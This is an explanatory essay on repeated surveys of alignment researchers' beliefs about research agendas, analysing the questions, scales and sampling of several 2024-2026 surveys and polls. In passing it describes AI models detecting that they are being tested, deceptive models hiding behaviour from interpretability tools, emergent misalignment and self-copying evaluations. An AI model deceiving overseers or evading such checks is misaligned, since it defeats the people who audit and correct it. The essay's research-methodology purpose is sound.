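# Repeated surveys of alignment researchers' beliefs about which research agendas will work

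## What a repeated survey of research beliefs is meant to show

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend and preventing them from causing serious unintended harm. Much of it concerns future systems that could outperform the people who check their work, so researchers cannot yet test their methods on the systems they are meant for. Researchers disagree about which research agendas will still be useful when such systems arrive, and opinion in the field shifts over time.

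A repeated survey of research beliefs asks researchers the same questions about those lines of work at intervals. It is meant to show whether opinions change because researchers learned something or because their colleagues, employers and funders changed their minds first. If eighty researchers lose faith in a line of work, a funder would want to know whether all eighty weighed the evidence or three did and the rest copied them. The fall in average confidence deserves much less weight if most of them copied.

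### Four research agendas

In this field, an agenda is a line of research with a shared method and aim. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues dozens of agendas, many with a rough estimate of staff. Its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and are specialists in almost none of them, so the headcounts are useful for little more than telling a crowded agenda from a tiny one.

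Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute, hoping to find dangerous aims or lies that its outputs would not reveal. Arb Research estimated that 100 to 200 full-time staff work on the branch that tries to reverse-engineer whole mechanisms.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise a system whose work people cannot check unaided. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, on the assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and measure where the supervision fails.

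Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it can copy itself to another computer without help. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people work on capability tests alone. A persistent concern is that models often detect that they are being tested.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are, and of how an agent could keep its goals while rewriting itself. Between one and ten people in the field work on self-modifying agents.

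Research agendas produce evidence about whether they work at very different rates. An evaluation can fail publicly within weeks of its release, while a theorem about idealised agents may not apply to any existing model. If researchers' confidence in agent foundations stays the same for a year, they may be stubborn, or they may have had no new evidence to respond to.

### Credence, and the limits of asking once

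A credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person assigns to a stated proposition being true. "Interpretability is promising" is too vague to assign a credence to. "By the end of 2032, an outside auditor with interpretability tools will be able to tell whether a leading AI model is deceiving its users" comes closer, though "leading" and "able to tell" would still need definitions. A researcher with a credence of 50% in that proposition would bet on either side at even odds. At 35%, she would want odds of almost two to one before betting that it is true.

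CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* uses "% agree" to stand for credence in its monthly polls. A group of 15 alignment researchers answered one month's questions before the public did. One commenter reported changing an answer "quite a lot" after learning what a question meant. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a stated credence can change a lot without anything happening in the world.

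Other surveys use ratings. *Expert Survey* (2025) multiplied each research area's importance score by its tractability score and called the product its promise, with a maximum of 25. Monitoring and oversight of AI agents scored 19.70. The main advantage of a credence over this kind of score is that events could show the credence to be mistaken.

Either kind of number, collected once, shows how opinions are distributed but not why people hold them. The 53 experts who took part in *Expert Survey* judged 105 areas between them, and six of the ten areas rated most promising involved evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The experts may have seen evaluations detect real dangers, or evaluations may have been where the jobs and grants were that year. The scores fit either explanation. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* has the same limitation. It found that alignment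 researchers generally doubted both that the field was on track to solve alignment and that its agendas covered the plausible approaches. (Arb Research notes that AE Studio funds its own programme of overlooked approaches, so the finding about coverage suits it, though that does not make the finding false.) A single round of questions cannot settle whether those doubts came from failed experiments or from researchers' conversations with one another.

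### What each explanation predicts

If researchers respond to evidence, their credences should stay fairly stable in quiet months and shift after informative results. They should shift in the direction of the result, and more for the agenda it concerns than for the others. A result that everybody expected should change hardly anyone's credences, however much attention it gets.

Herding means moving towards other people's views without new evidence about the question itself, for reasons ranging from wanting to fit in to sensibly respecting better-informed colleagues. If researchers herd, their credences should follow prominent people, funding or hiring. Their credences should change after a famous researcher changes field or a grant programme closes, even in a year with no significant results. They should not change after a strong result that no prominent person took up.

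Nobody has yet tracked a panel of safety researchers' credences about research agendas over time. The closest topic on which researchers have been asked the same questions repeatedly is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy institute RAND, reviews those forecasts. The median date AI researchers gave for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar survey a year later.

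A thirteen-year jump in forecasts could reflect new evidence or errors that forecasters share. Sarma and colleagues think that repeated questions can capture how experts update after large events, such as the release of the language model GPT-3. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of short timelines, moved his estimate in late 2025 from about 2027 to about 2030, they counted this as a healthy sign that forecasters update on evidence. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction.

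The direction of the jump rules out a "moving horizon", which some analysts have described as a habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever the question is asked. That habit would push the median about a year later with each passing year, but the median moved thirteen years earlier. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This is some evidence against the crudest form of herding, in which an employer fixes what its staff believe. It concerns AGI forecasts, though, and beliefs about agendas may be more sensitive to an employer's plans, since those plans determine who works on what.

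### One fall in credence, two histories

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose eighty researchers state their credence in the sentence above about interpretability and deception. The average is 50% in January and 35% the next January.

In one scenario, a team publishes a careful test in March showing that the leading interpretability tools do no better than simple questioning on models the team had trained to deceive. Researchers read the paper and become less confident in interpretability. In the other scenario, there is no such paper, but in October a large funder closes its interpretability programme, two famous researchers move to evaluations work, and other researchers' opinions shift the same way.

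An annual survey with one question yields 50% and 35% in both histories. More waves (rounds of the survey) and a second agenda pull them apart:

| Average credence (invented) | January | May | September | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, negative paper in March | 50% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Evaluations, same history | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Interpretability, funder leaves in October | 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
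| Evaluations, same history | 40% | 40% | 40% | 48% |

Timing helps distinguish the two histories. In the history with the paper, nearly all of the fall comes between January and May, when the paper was published. In the history with the funder, credence doesn't change until October. The comparison agenda also helps, because credence in evaluations rises by eight points in a year when nobody learned anything about evaluations. A comparison agenda also helps rule out general pessimism as the explanation. If credence in every agenda had dropped by fifteen points, a paper about interpretability tools would be an unlikely cause.

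In a real year, the funder may have left because of the paper, in which case both causes arrive within weeks of each other and the averages do little to separate them. Individual records can still help. Suppose half of the eighty researchers depend on the funder's grants. If the paper moved people on its merits, grantees and non-grantees should both end up near 35%. If grantees fell from 50% to 22% while everyone else fell only to 48%, the average would again be 35%, but the loss of funding would look like the better explanation. Even then, the paper's evidence could explain the difference, since grantees work on interpretability and probably read the paper more closely than others did. To check this, the organisers would have to ask people what they had read.

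Worse, the average may change even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 40 enthusiasts give an agenda a 70% chance of working and 40 sceptics give it 30%, for an average of 50%. If 10 enthusiasts and 70 sceptics answer the following year, all with the same credences as before, the average falls to 35% only because the mix of respondents changed.

In a repeated cross-section, the organisers ask a new sample the same questions each time. They can track the average answer, but they cannot tell whether it shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In a panel, they ask the same people each time, so they can see who changed their minds, by how much, and between which two surveys.

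### Private belief, stated belief and choice of work

So far the argument has treated "what researchers believe" as one quantity. A survey might record any of three, and they can come apart.

A researcher's private belief about an agenda is the probability she would bet on if nobody were watching. Her stated belief is the probability she gives a surveyor, colleague or grant committee, and her choice of work is how she spends her working time. Survey answers are stated beliefs. Anonymity may bring them closer to private beliefs, but no questionnaire can measure private beliefs directly.

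A gap between private and stated belief is another possible explanation for the invented case. A researcher at a company whose safety plans depend on interpretability might privately think it has a 30% chance of working but say 50%. When the company changes its plans, she becomes willing to say 30%. Her stated credence has dropped by twenty points right after her employer's decision, which looks like a clear case of herding, even though her private belief hasn't changed.

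Researchers' choice of work is easier to observe than their beliefs, because it shows up in papers and job moves, but it is a poor guide to those beliefs. A researcher may give agent foundations a 5% chance of mattering and still work on it, because so few others do that one more person could make a difference. Another may rate interpretability above every other agenda but work on evaluations because that was the job available.

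A real episode from 2025 has all of these complications. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that interpretability researchers use to split a model's internal activity into separate, human-readable features. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a post reporting negative results for the method on practical tasks, and its title announced that they were "deprioritising" it. The field offers little better public evidence of researchers responding to results, since the people who obtained the result then changed their own work. But the change was a team's, and the title doesn't state how confident any individual was in the method before or after the result.

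Work continued elsewhere. In the same year, Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people worked on sparse coding, the wider family that includes these tools. It listed 44 outputs from that work and gave the funders as "everyone, roughly". The critiques in that entry include a post whose title describes the sparse-autoencoder "bubble" as popping but the method as still promising, so at least one writer thought the method's popularity no longer matched its promise.

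The post reported a negative result and also announced that a well-known team was leaving the agenda. If the credences of researchers outside Google DeepMind had fallen the following month, the timing would not have shown whether they were responding to the evidence or following the team. Comparing people who had studied the experiments with people who had only heard the news could help separate the two explanations. A negative result of similar quality from a little-known group would be a better test.

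It is as hard to tell why researchers rush into an agenda as why they leave one. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, which they named emergent misalignment. Arb Research describes it as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", with 10 to 50 people working on it. The newcomers may have become more confident that this work will help make AI safe. They may also have seen experiments that needed few resources and gave surprising results, which is a good reason to start a project but little evidence that it will help make AI safe.

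How closely researchers' choice of work reflects their beliefs also depends on how much choice they have. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." If he is right, a move between agendas inside OpenAI is better evidence of a researcher's beliefs than the same move at a firm where managers assign projects. However, he is describing his own company, and the company still decides whom to hire.

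## What safety researchers have been asked about research agendas

Researchers' choice of work is a poor guide to their beliefs. Since 2024, at least four organisations have asked people in AI safety directly what they think of the field's agendas. AE Studio asked how promising each line of work looked. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked how much harm each could prevent and how far $10 million would advance it. The organisers of a 2026 summit asked which fields should get more resources, and CaML asked whether certain things would happen. Because the questions differed, a researcher could seem enthusiastic about interpretability in one survey and doubtful in another without having changed her mind.

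### How promising an agenda looks

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers in the spring of 2024. The organisers recruited nearly all of them by posting a form on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where alignment researchers discuss much of their work, and offered to give $40 to charity for each respondent with a current grant for alignment research. The list of donations covers 93 people, so perhaps a quarter of the sample did not qualify or never picked a charity. The organisers kept everyone in the analysis and reported that stricter filters left the main results unchanged.

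Respondents rated each research direction on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising", which AE Studio scored from −2 to +2 and summed. It took the directions from an earlier catalogue of active agendas and grouped them into a few broad categories. Evaluations and interpretability scored highest. Methods for making current kinds of model behave well, such as removing deception, editing a trained model and making its goals robust, scored second. Plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves scored lower. Theory scored lowest, including work on provably safe designs and on corrigibility, which is a system's tendency to let people correct it. Agent foundations would presumably belong in that category too.

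AE Studio suspects that evaluations and interpretability were the most popular agendas because progress on them is easier to measure and brings more prestige. That may be right, but AE Studio did not ask respondents for their reasons, and it says its own favoured approaches would probably all fall into the unpopular theory group. It also tested whether personality traits went with particular opinions. People who discounted future money more steeply rated theory slightly higher (a correlation of 0.19, with a p-value of 0.03). With so many traits and opinions compared, a few correlations of that size should appear by chance, so this one explains very little about respondents' preferences.

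Two of the survey's more general questions show how much answers can depend on wording. Respondents generally doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, but they were not pessimistic about significant progress by then. The two answers are compatible, since a field can make a lot of progress on a problem and still not solve it in time. But if one survey had asked about being on track in 2024 and another had asked about significant progress in 2026, the difference would have looked like a rise in optimism.

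*Expert Survey*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ran between December 2024 and March 2025, divided the field much more finely, into 105 areas in 20 categories. The organisers mainly invited researchers whose papers they had listed as examples of each area. They wrote to 470 people, then to another 45 in categories that had drawn few answers, and 53 of the 515 took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, but could skip any they did not know well.

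For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". Promise is the product of the two average ratings, so the two-year, $10 million limit puts slow or expensive agendas at a disadvantage.

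Respondents rated 5.2 areas each on average, so the average area had fewer than three raters. The organisers dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, but some of the top-ranked areas had barely more. Work on predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a promise score of 21.25. All three people who rated its importance gave it 5. If one of them had chosen 4, the area would have scored 19.83 and ranked third, behind evaluations of help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (three raters) and evaluations of deception and scheming (four). The sixth-placed area, finding abilities that a model has kept hidden or that nobody has measured, had 16 raters, so its score of 18.59 is a better guide to what respondents thought than the scores above it.

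The organisers call the results directional. They say an area needed to average at least 4 for both importance and tractability to make their list of the 15 most promising, but two of the 15 scored 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability.

The area that scored 3.50 was the study of how language models reason and where their reasoning fails. It tied for twelfth place, at 17.5, with testing and applying interpretability methods. Three raters gave the study of model reasoning full marks for importance but doubted that $10 million would advance it much. Interpretability methods scored 4.38 for importance (eight raters) and 4.00 for tractability (seven).

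Scalable oversight did worse, at least in one of its older forms. Nine people rated iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for training increasingly strong AI systems while people keep control of each step. Their ratings averaged 4.00 for importance and 3.22 for tractability, which gives a promise score of about 12.9. Nine people also rated building automated tools that track what AI agents do, and those ratings averaged 4.67 and 4.22. Both areas involve supervising AI systems, so a survey that grouped them under "oversight" would have blended them into one middling score.

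*Expert Survey* also emphasizes that 52 of its 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability, which it calls "broad optimism". This threshold was easy to meet, since each respondent rated about five areas, all in categories they had chosen because they knew them, and only one area had to score that high.

### Where more resources should go

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed those due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. They were leaders and prominent thinkers from across the field of existential risk, and many were not technical researchers.

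In one question, attendees were asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Support for more resources was highest for the risk of people using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78. Misaligned AI taking over, the risk that most alignment agendas address, averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

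Respondents also chose up to three sub-fields, from a list of 14, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered, or about nine. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest. If everyone had picked three sub-fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one, slightly more than the share who chose technical research.

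This result is very weak evidence of whether the attendees thought technical research would work, because they were choosing where the next unit of effort should go. Someone who believes that interpretability will probably succeed might leave technical research off her list because it already has plenty of staff and money, and one respondent said that their answers to the question about risks focused mainly on what seemed most neglected. The list also had a single entry for all technical safety research, so respondents could not say that they wanted far more interpretability and far less theory. In their memos, the attendees argued over whether using AI to automate alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope, but the survey had no question about this.

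### Statements about what will happen

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings and runs polls partly to plan its own research. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports on its July 2026 round. CaML first sent 14 statements privately to an invited group, most of whom work on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The report lists 14 people in the group, though one version of the announcement gave the number as 15. CaML then posted the same statements and one more on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they drew 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement.

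The statement most directly about a research agenda was "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that reverse-engineers models. CaML defined deceptive AIs as those trying to hide features of themselves from humans and operators. A model might do this, for example, by storing the same information along several pathways or by moving it into a form that the tools do not capture. CaML asked people to think about roughly the next two years.

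On the forum, 84% of voters agreed, the second-strongest result of the round. The invited group was close to evenly split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). With 14 people and a standard deviation of 2.6, the standard error is about 0.7. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of a larger group of researchers, that group's average could have been anywhere between about −1 and +1.8.

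The 84% and +0.4 figures measure different things, so they don't show that the invited group was far more hopeful about interpretability, though it probably was somewhat more hopeful. The 84% is the share of voters above neutral, however slightly, while +0.4 is an average that takes account of how strongly people felt. If nine of the 14 had answered +2, one had answered 0 and four had answered −3, the average would be +0.4 even though nearly two-thirds had agreed.

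Comments from the invited group suggest that respondents disagreed partly about the circumstances in which models would evade the tools. One person thought models would do so only under strong training pressure or if they had great influence over training. Another expected a cat-and-mouse contest with no permanent winner. This second view is hard to place on an agree–disagree scale because it implies that the statement will be true in some months and false in others.

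The meaning of the forum's numbers was also unclear. The forum's scale runs from 100% disagree through neutral to 100% agree. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) had used it for CaML's first round in June. Tidmarsh told one respondent then that 100% agree meant "definitely true" and 30% disagree meant "probably not", which would make neutral a credence of 50%. But the July instructions said that "% agree" was the respondent's credence. A voter who took this literally and thought the interpretability statement had a 30% chance of being true would have answered "30% agree". Her vote would have counted towards the 84% as agreement, although she thought the statement was probably false. The totals do not show how many people did this.

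CaML also asked whether s-risk research was making good progress and was on track. Only three of 73 forum voters agreed, and the average was −2.0. The 2024 question about alignment research also used the phrase "on track" and got similarly pessimistic answers. The two results do not show that pessimism has lasted, though, because the 2024 question covered all of alignment and CaML's covered a small field within or beside it.

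### Surveys about danger

Most surveys of AI experts have covered how dangerous AI is or when it will reach some level of ability, but not which research agendas will work. In 2021, for example, Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to turn out far worse than it could have, either because humanity did too little technical safety research or because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The same year, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers which routes to an AI catastrophe they found most likely.

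A newer survey is useful here mainly because it shows that many AI experts don't know the terms that a question about research agendas would use. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. He asked how well they knew various technical terms. 58% of respondents, and 63% of the academics among them, had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the name. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. If asked how likely scalable oversight is to work, respondents unfamiliar with the term would mostly be guessing what it means.

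Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field gives their average agreement with nine statements. These averages almost certainly come from seven people, because all nine are rounded multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for instance, and 4.71 is 33/7).

Unlike the agenda surveys, this survey put the same questions to the same people twice. Field asked respondents how much they agreed with the nine statements, such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and then randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote about AI arriving soon. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine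 statements again. The published averages are labelled "pre" because they come from before the reading. Because the readings were randomly assigned, this design can credibly show whether a particular argument changes opinions within a single sitting, but not how a year of results changes them. None of the nine statements was about a research agenda.

| Survey | Respondents | Question closest to an agenda | Scale | Result |
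|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers, recruited through forum posts | How promising is this research direction? | Five points, −2 to +2, added up | Evaluations and interpretability highest, theory lowest |
| *Expert Survey*, December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 of 515 invited experts | Would solving this area reduce severe harm, and would $10 million advance it? | Two five-point ratings, averaged and multiplied (maximum 25) | Prediction of new abilities first, on three or four raters; interpretability methods thirteenth |
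| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts, about 9% of them safety researchers | None; nine statements about AGI and its risks | Five points, before and after a reading | No result on agendas |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Which sub-fields most need significantly more resources? | Up to three choices out of 14 | Technical safety research tenth, chosen by 15% |
| Brazilek and colleagues, June 2026 | Forum voters | Is alignment to specific values underrated relative to control? | 100% disagree to 100% agree | No question on interpretability |
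| CaML, July 2026 | 14 invited people; about 96 forum votes per statement | Will deceptive AIs be able to hide from interpretability tools? | −5 to +5 | 84% of forum voters agreed; invited group averaged +0.4 |

### Interpretability from 2024 to 2026

In order of date, the answers seem to show declining confidence in interpretability. In 2024, alignment researchers rated it, along with evaluations, above everything else. A year later, its highest-ranked areas placed only twelfth and thirteenth. By the summer of 2026, 84% of voters expected deceptive models to get past interpretability tools. One plausible cause is the negative results on sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind's team published in 2025.

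Interpretability's drop from the top in 2024 to twelfth in early 2025 largely reflects how the two surveys divided up research. AE Studio used a handful of broad groups and included evaluations in one of them. *Expert Survey* split evaluations into many separate areas, which took most of the places above interpretability. Thirteenth out of the 76 areas with enough ratings is still in the top fifth. The dates also give little support to the idea that opinion shifted, because the survey closed in early March 2025 and many of its respondents had answered by January.

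In the remaining comparison, between 2024 and July 2026, the difference in results could come from a real change of opinion or from a change in who answered, the proposition or the scale. All four may have contributed, and the two results alone can't show how much each did. Someone who knew the size of three of these effects could work out the fourth, but nobody has measured any of them for this pair of surveys.

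CaML's own results give some idea of how much the choice of respondents can matter. One July statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks is more important than work on extinction and other existential risks. The forum voters averaged −1.2 and the invited group averaged +1.2. If −5 stands for a credence of 0% and +5 for 100%, those averages correspond to 38% and 62%. The two groups therefore differed by 24 points in the same round of polls, with no time for research to change anyone's mind. A typical gap would be smaller, since this was the widest in the round and CaML had added some clarifications before the forum vote. But if the groups had answered two years apart, even a gap half that size could be mistaken for a serious loss of confidence.

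The 2024 and 2026 surveys certainly had different groups of respondents. The 2024 survey was for alignment researchers, while anyone on the forum could vote in the 2026 one. CaML also invited 14 people, who mostly worked on s-risks. Some people may well have answered both surveys, but the 2024 responses are anonymous. The only obvious link is Cameron Berg, who helped write up the 2024 survey and was among those CaML invited.

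The two surveys also asked about different propositions, which is a harder problem than the change in respondents because it would remain even if the same people had answered both. A researcher might think that interpretability tools will catch clumsy deception in the next few generations of models, but that cleverer models will learn to evade them. In 2024 she could call interpretability "very promising" because catching the clumsy cases could save a lot of trouble, and in 2026 she could strongly agree that deceptive AIs will be able to hide from the tools. She would seem to have become more pessimistic, even though her views hadn't changed. A colleague might even call interpretability promising precisely because present tools are easy to evade and better ones are badly needed.

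Scores on the earlier scale can be converted to the later one, but the result is meaningless because a score near zero means different things on the two scales. Agreement with the 2026 statement counts against interpretability, so the conversion reverses the sign, and +0.4 on a scale that ends at 5 becomes −0.16 on one that ends at 2. On the earlier scale, a score near zero means that people find an agenda neither promising nor unpromising. On the later one, it can mean that people are unsure, that they disagree strongly with one another, or that they think the answer depends on the model. CaML notes that it could not tell a neutral answer from an uncertain one.

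The summit results are no better as a third data point, because they cover technical research as a whole and concern how to allocate resources.

Evaluations scored highly in both 2024 and early 2025, even though the surveys used different recruitment, definitions of promise and lists of agendas. This is fairly good evidence that many safety researchers thought well of evaluations in that period. Theory scored poorly both times, but the term mostly referred to different work in each survey. AE Studio's respondents marked down work on provably safe designs and corrigibility, while the lowest-scoring areas in *Expert Survey* were classical questions about machine learning, such as why very large networks do not simply memorise their training data. A researcher could easily care about one of these kinds of theory and have no interest in the other.

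### Whether anyone has asked the same researchers twice

CaML's second round of polls came six weeks after its first, on the same forum, but repeated only the format. None of July's 15 statements appears among the seven from June. The polls had looked like the best candidate for a series, and one reader who commented on the July round understood that CaML was repeating them over time and thought this would make the results more useful.

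Some of the June and July statements look similar but differ in meaning. In June, voters considered whether "Alignment to specific values is underrated in research relative to control". In July, they considered whether the risk of values alignment backfiring outweighs its expected benefits. A person could agree with both if she thinks the work is risky but still neglected by researchers. Another June statement was that research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on. The closest July statement was that research on AI suffering has higher marginal value than research on AI consciousness. Someone might think both subjects hopeless and still prefer one to the other, so a vote on the July statement is little evidence of a person's view on the June one.

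Michael Dickens, Dawn Drescher, Tristan Katz and Cameron Holmes took part in both rounds. They commented on the June statements under their own names and were in the invited group that answered in July. If CaML had repeated even one statement about an agenda, it could have had two responses to it from at least four people. Four is far too few to draw conclusions about the field, but it would have been a start. No third round appears to have followed by early October 2026.

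There also appears to be no published panel that has asked the same alignment researchers for their credences about agendas more than once. A small panel could have gone unnoticed, and a company or funder could be running one privately. But two organisations that have worked on the problem write as if they know of none. *Expert Survey* suggests that a continuously updated "live" version could track changes in priorities as they happen. CaML says it would love to see others track agreement and disagreement among alignment researchers more accurately than its own polls do.

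One reason for the gap is that each survey has started from scratch. *Expert Survey* claims to be the first to quantify expert judgement across a comprehensive set of technical topics, and does not mention AE Studio's survey in its account of earlier ones. AE Studio's list was much coarser, so the claim may be fair. Still, repeating AE Studio's five-point question for a few broad agendas would have taken respondents a minute or two and given the field its first repeated measurement.

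The existing surveys probably can't be turned into a panel now, because AE Studio released its data without names and *Expert Survey* collected its responses anonymously. Even if dozens of researchers answered both, nobody can match up their answers. Anonymity was a reasonable choice for surveys that asked people to rate their colleagues' work.

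## Wording a question about promise so that it can be repeated

Repeating AE Studio's five-point question would be quick, but the answers would be hard to interpret because each researcher decides what "promising" means and may decide differently the following year. She might mean that the agenda will probably reach its goal, that reaching it would do a lot of good, that one more researcher would make a difference, or that too few people are working on the agenda given its importance. A survey that runs for years has to distinguish these meanings, because a single piece of news can raise a researcher's rating under one and lower it under another.

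### How good news can make an agenda less promising

Suppose 50 researchers work on an agenda, and each has an independent 1% chance of solving its central problem. The agenda fails only if all 50 fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. A 51st researcher makes a difference only if the other 50 fail, which has a probability of 60.5%, so she adds 1% of 60.5%, or about 0.6 percentage points. In general, if n researchers each have an independent chance q, the agenda succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, and one more researcher adds q(1 − q)^n.

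Then a team publishes a result that doubles everyone's chance to 2%, and over the next year 50 more people join.

| | Researchers | Chance for each | Agenda succeeds | One more researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 0.61 points |
| Just after it | 50 | 2% | 63.6% | 0.73 points |
| After 50 people join | 100 | 2% | 86.7% | 0.27 points |

Over the whole period, the probability of success more than doubles, while the value of one more researcher falls by more than half. A respondent would correctly report a large rise if they took "promising" to mean "likely to work", but a fall if they took it to mean "a good place to send my next student". The answers also depend on the survey date, because both numbers are up just after the result and diverge only once people have moved. The independence assumption is false, since real researchers copy and help one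 another, but crowding would usually have a similar effect in a more realistic model.

The value of success hasn't changed in this example, but news about a different agenda could change it. If evaluations begin to catch most deceptive models, an interpretability tool that catches the same models is worth less. A question about value therefore has to specify what the world would look like without the agenda. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, did this for the whole field by asking participants to imagine a world in which an existential catastrophe would happen if the safety community did nothing. A questionnaire has to spell out such a hypothetical because no interviewer is there to help respondents through it.

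Organisers don't need to ask about neglectedness, because they can estimate, at least roughly, how many people work on an agenda, and those estimates will be better than the impressions of eighty researchers. The other three each need a question.

### The trouble with multiplying ratings

*Expert Survey* used separate statements to measure importance and tractability, then multiplied the two ratings into a promise score, but neither statement covers how likely anyone is to solve an area's core problems. A respondent could strongly agree that $10 million would bring measurable progress on detecting deception and still expect no one to solve the problem, so an area can have a high promise score even when respondents think success is very unlikely.

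The multiplication is also hard to defend. Ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Numbering them 1 to 5 is a convention, and the ranking depends on it. Access control, which covers restrictions on who can reach a model and how, averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Iterated distillation and amplification averaged 4.00 and 3.22. The products are 13.06 and 12.88, so access control ranks higher. If the same answers are numbered 0 to 4, the products become 6.56 and 6.66, and the order reverses. On AE Studio's numbering, from −2 to +2, the method would fail because an area that everyone gave the lowest rating for both importance and tractability would score +4, the maximum.

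Another problem is that different people can rate the two factors. The top-ranked area, on predicting new abilities, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. At least one person therefore judged whether money would help without judging whether the work mattered, perhaps because they answered "I don't know" on importance. If that person had rated its importance below 5, the area would not have ranked first.

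Even when the same people rate both factors, multiplying the average ratings can produce a promise score that no rater would give. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Each rater's scores multiply to 5, but both averages are 3, so the product of the averages is 9.

The score's worst flaw in a repeated survey is that it hides the cause of a change. A fall from 20 to 16 could mean that researchers now think the problem matters less, or that they think it matters just as much but have seen money fail to solve it. Only the second would follow naturally from a disappointing experiment. Organisers can avoid this confusion by publishing the two ratings separately.

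### Agreement scales and credences

In its July instructions, CaML asked voters for credences, but many of the statements were too vague to assign one to. Vasco Grilo, a forum member who had seen the July questions early, told CaML that he wanted to take part but did not know how to answer. One statement was that benchmarks "will become useless" because models can tell when someone is testing them. Grilo asked whether this meant 90%, 99% or 99.9% of benchmarks, and how useless they would have to be. He said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He advised clarifying each question until it could appear on Metaculus, a forecasting site where each question comes with rules for settling it.

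Jonah Woodward replied for CaML that extra clarification might make the polls less accessible. That is a fair defence of a public poll that takes under five minutes and is partly meant to start arguments, but it is much weaker for a panel of specialists who answer a few questions several times a year and can be expected to read a paragraph.

The comments on the poll suggest that Grilo's point about wording matters. In CaML's comment thread, one voter admitted that he had first read the benchmark statement backwards. Another hoped that benchmarks would remain useful because models would be unsure whether they were being tested, and someone replied that a model with that doubt might already behave differently. The statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering produced the widest spread of votes on the forum. According to CaML, people who agreed tended to compare the attention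 non-human suffering gets with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed compared it with ordinary human attitudes. Some of the spread probably arose because the two groups were answering different questions.

Answers at the midpoint of the scale are also hard to interpret, because they may come from researchers who have studied an agenda and think its chances are even, or from researchers who have never heard of it. Suppose all 40 members of a panel answer 50% in the first wave because they know nothing about the agenda. A year later, after reading the papers, 20 say 80% and 20 say 20%. The average is still 50%, although every member has now formed a view.

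Switching to credences doesn't fix this, since people also say 50% when they have no idea. An "I don't know" option helps, and so does a question about how much of the relevant work the respondent has read. Organisers should publish the number of "I don't know" answers in every wave. If that number falls from 30 to 5, the averages before and after are taken over different sets of people.

### A statement that researchers could bet on

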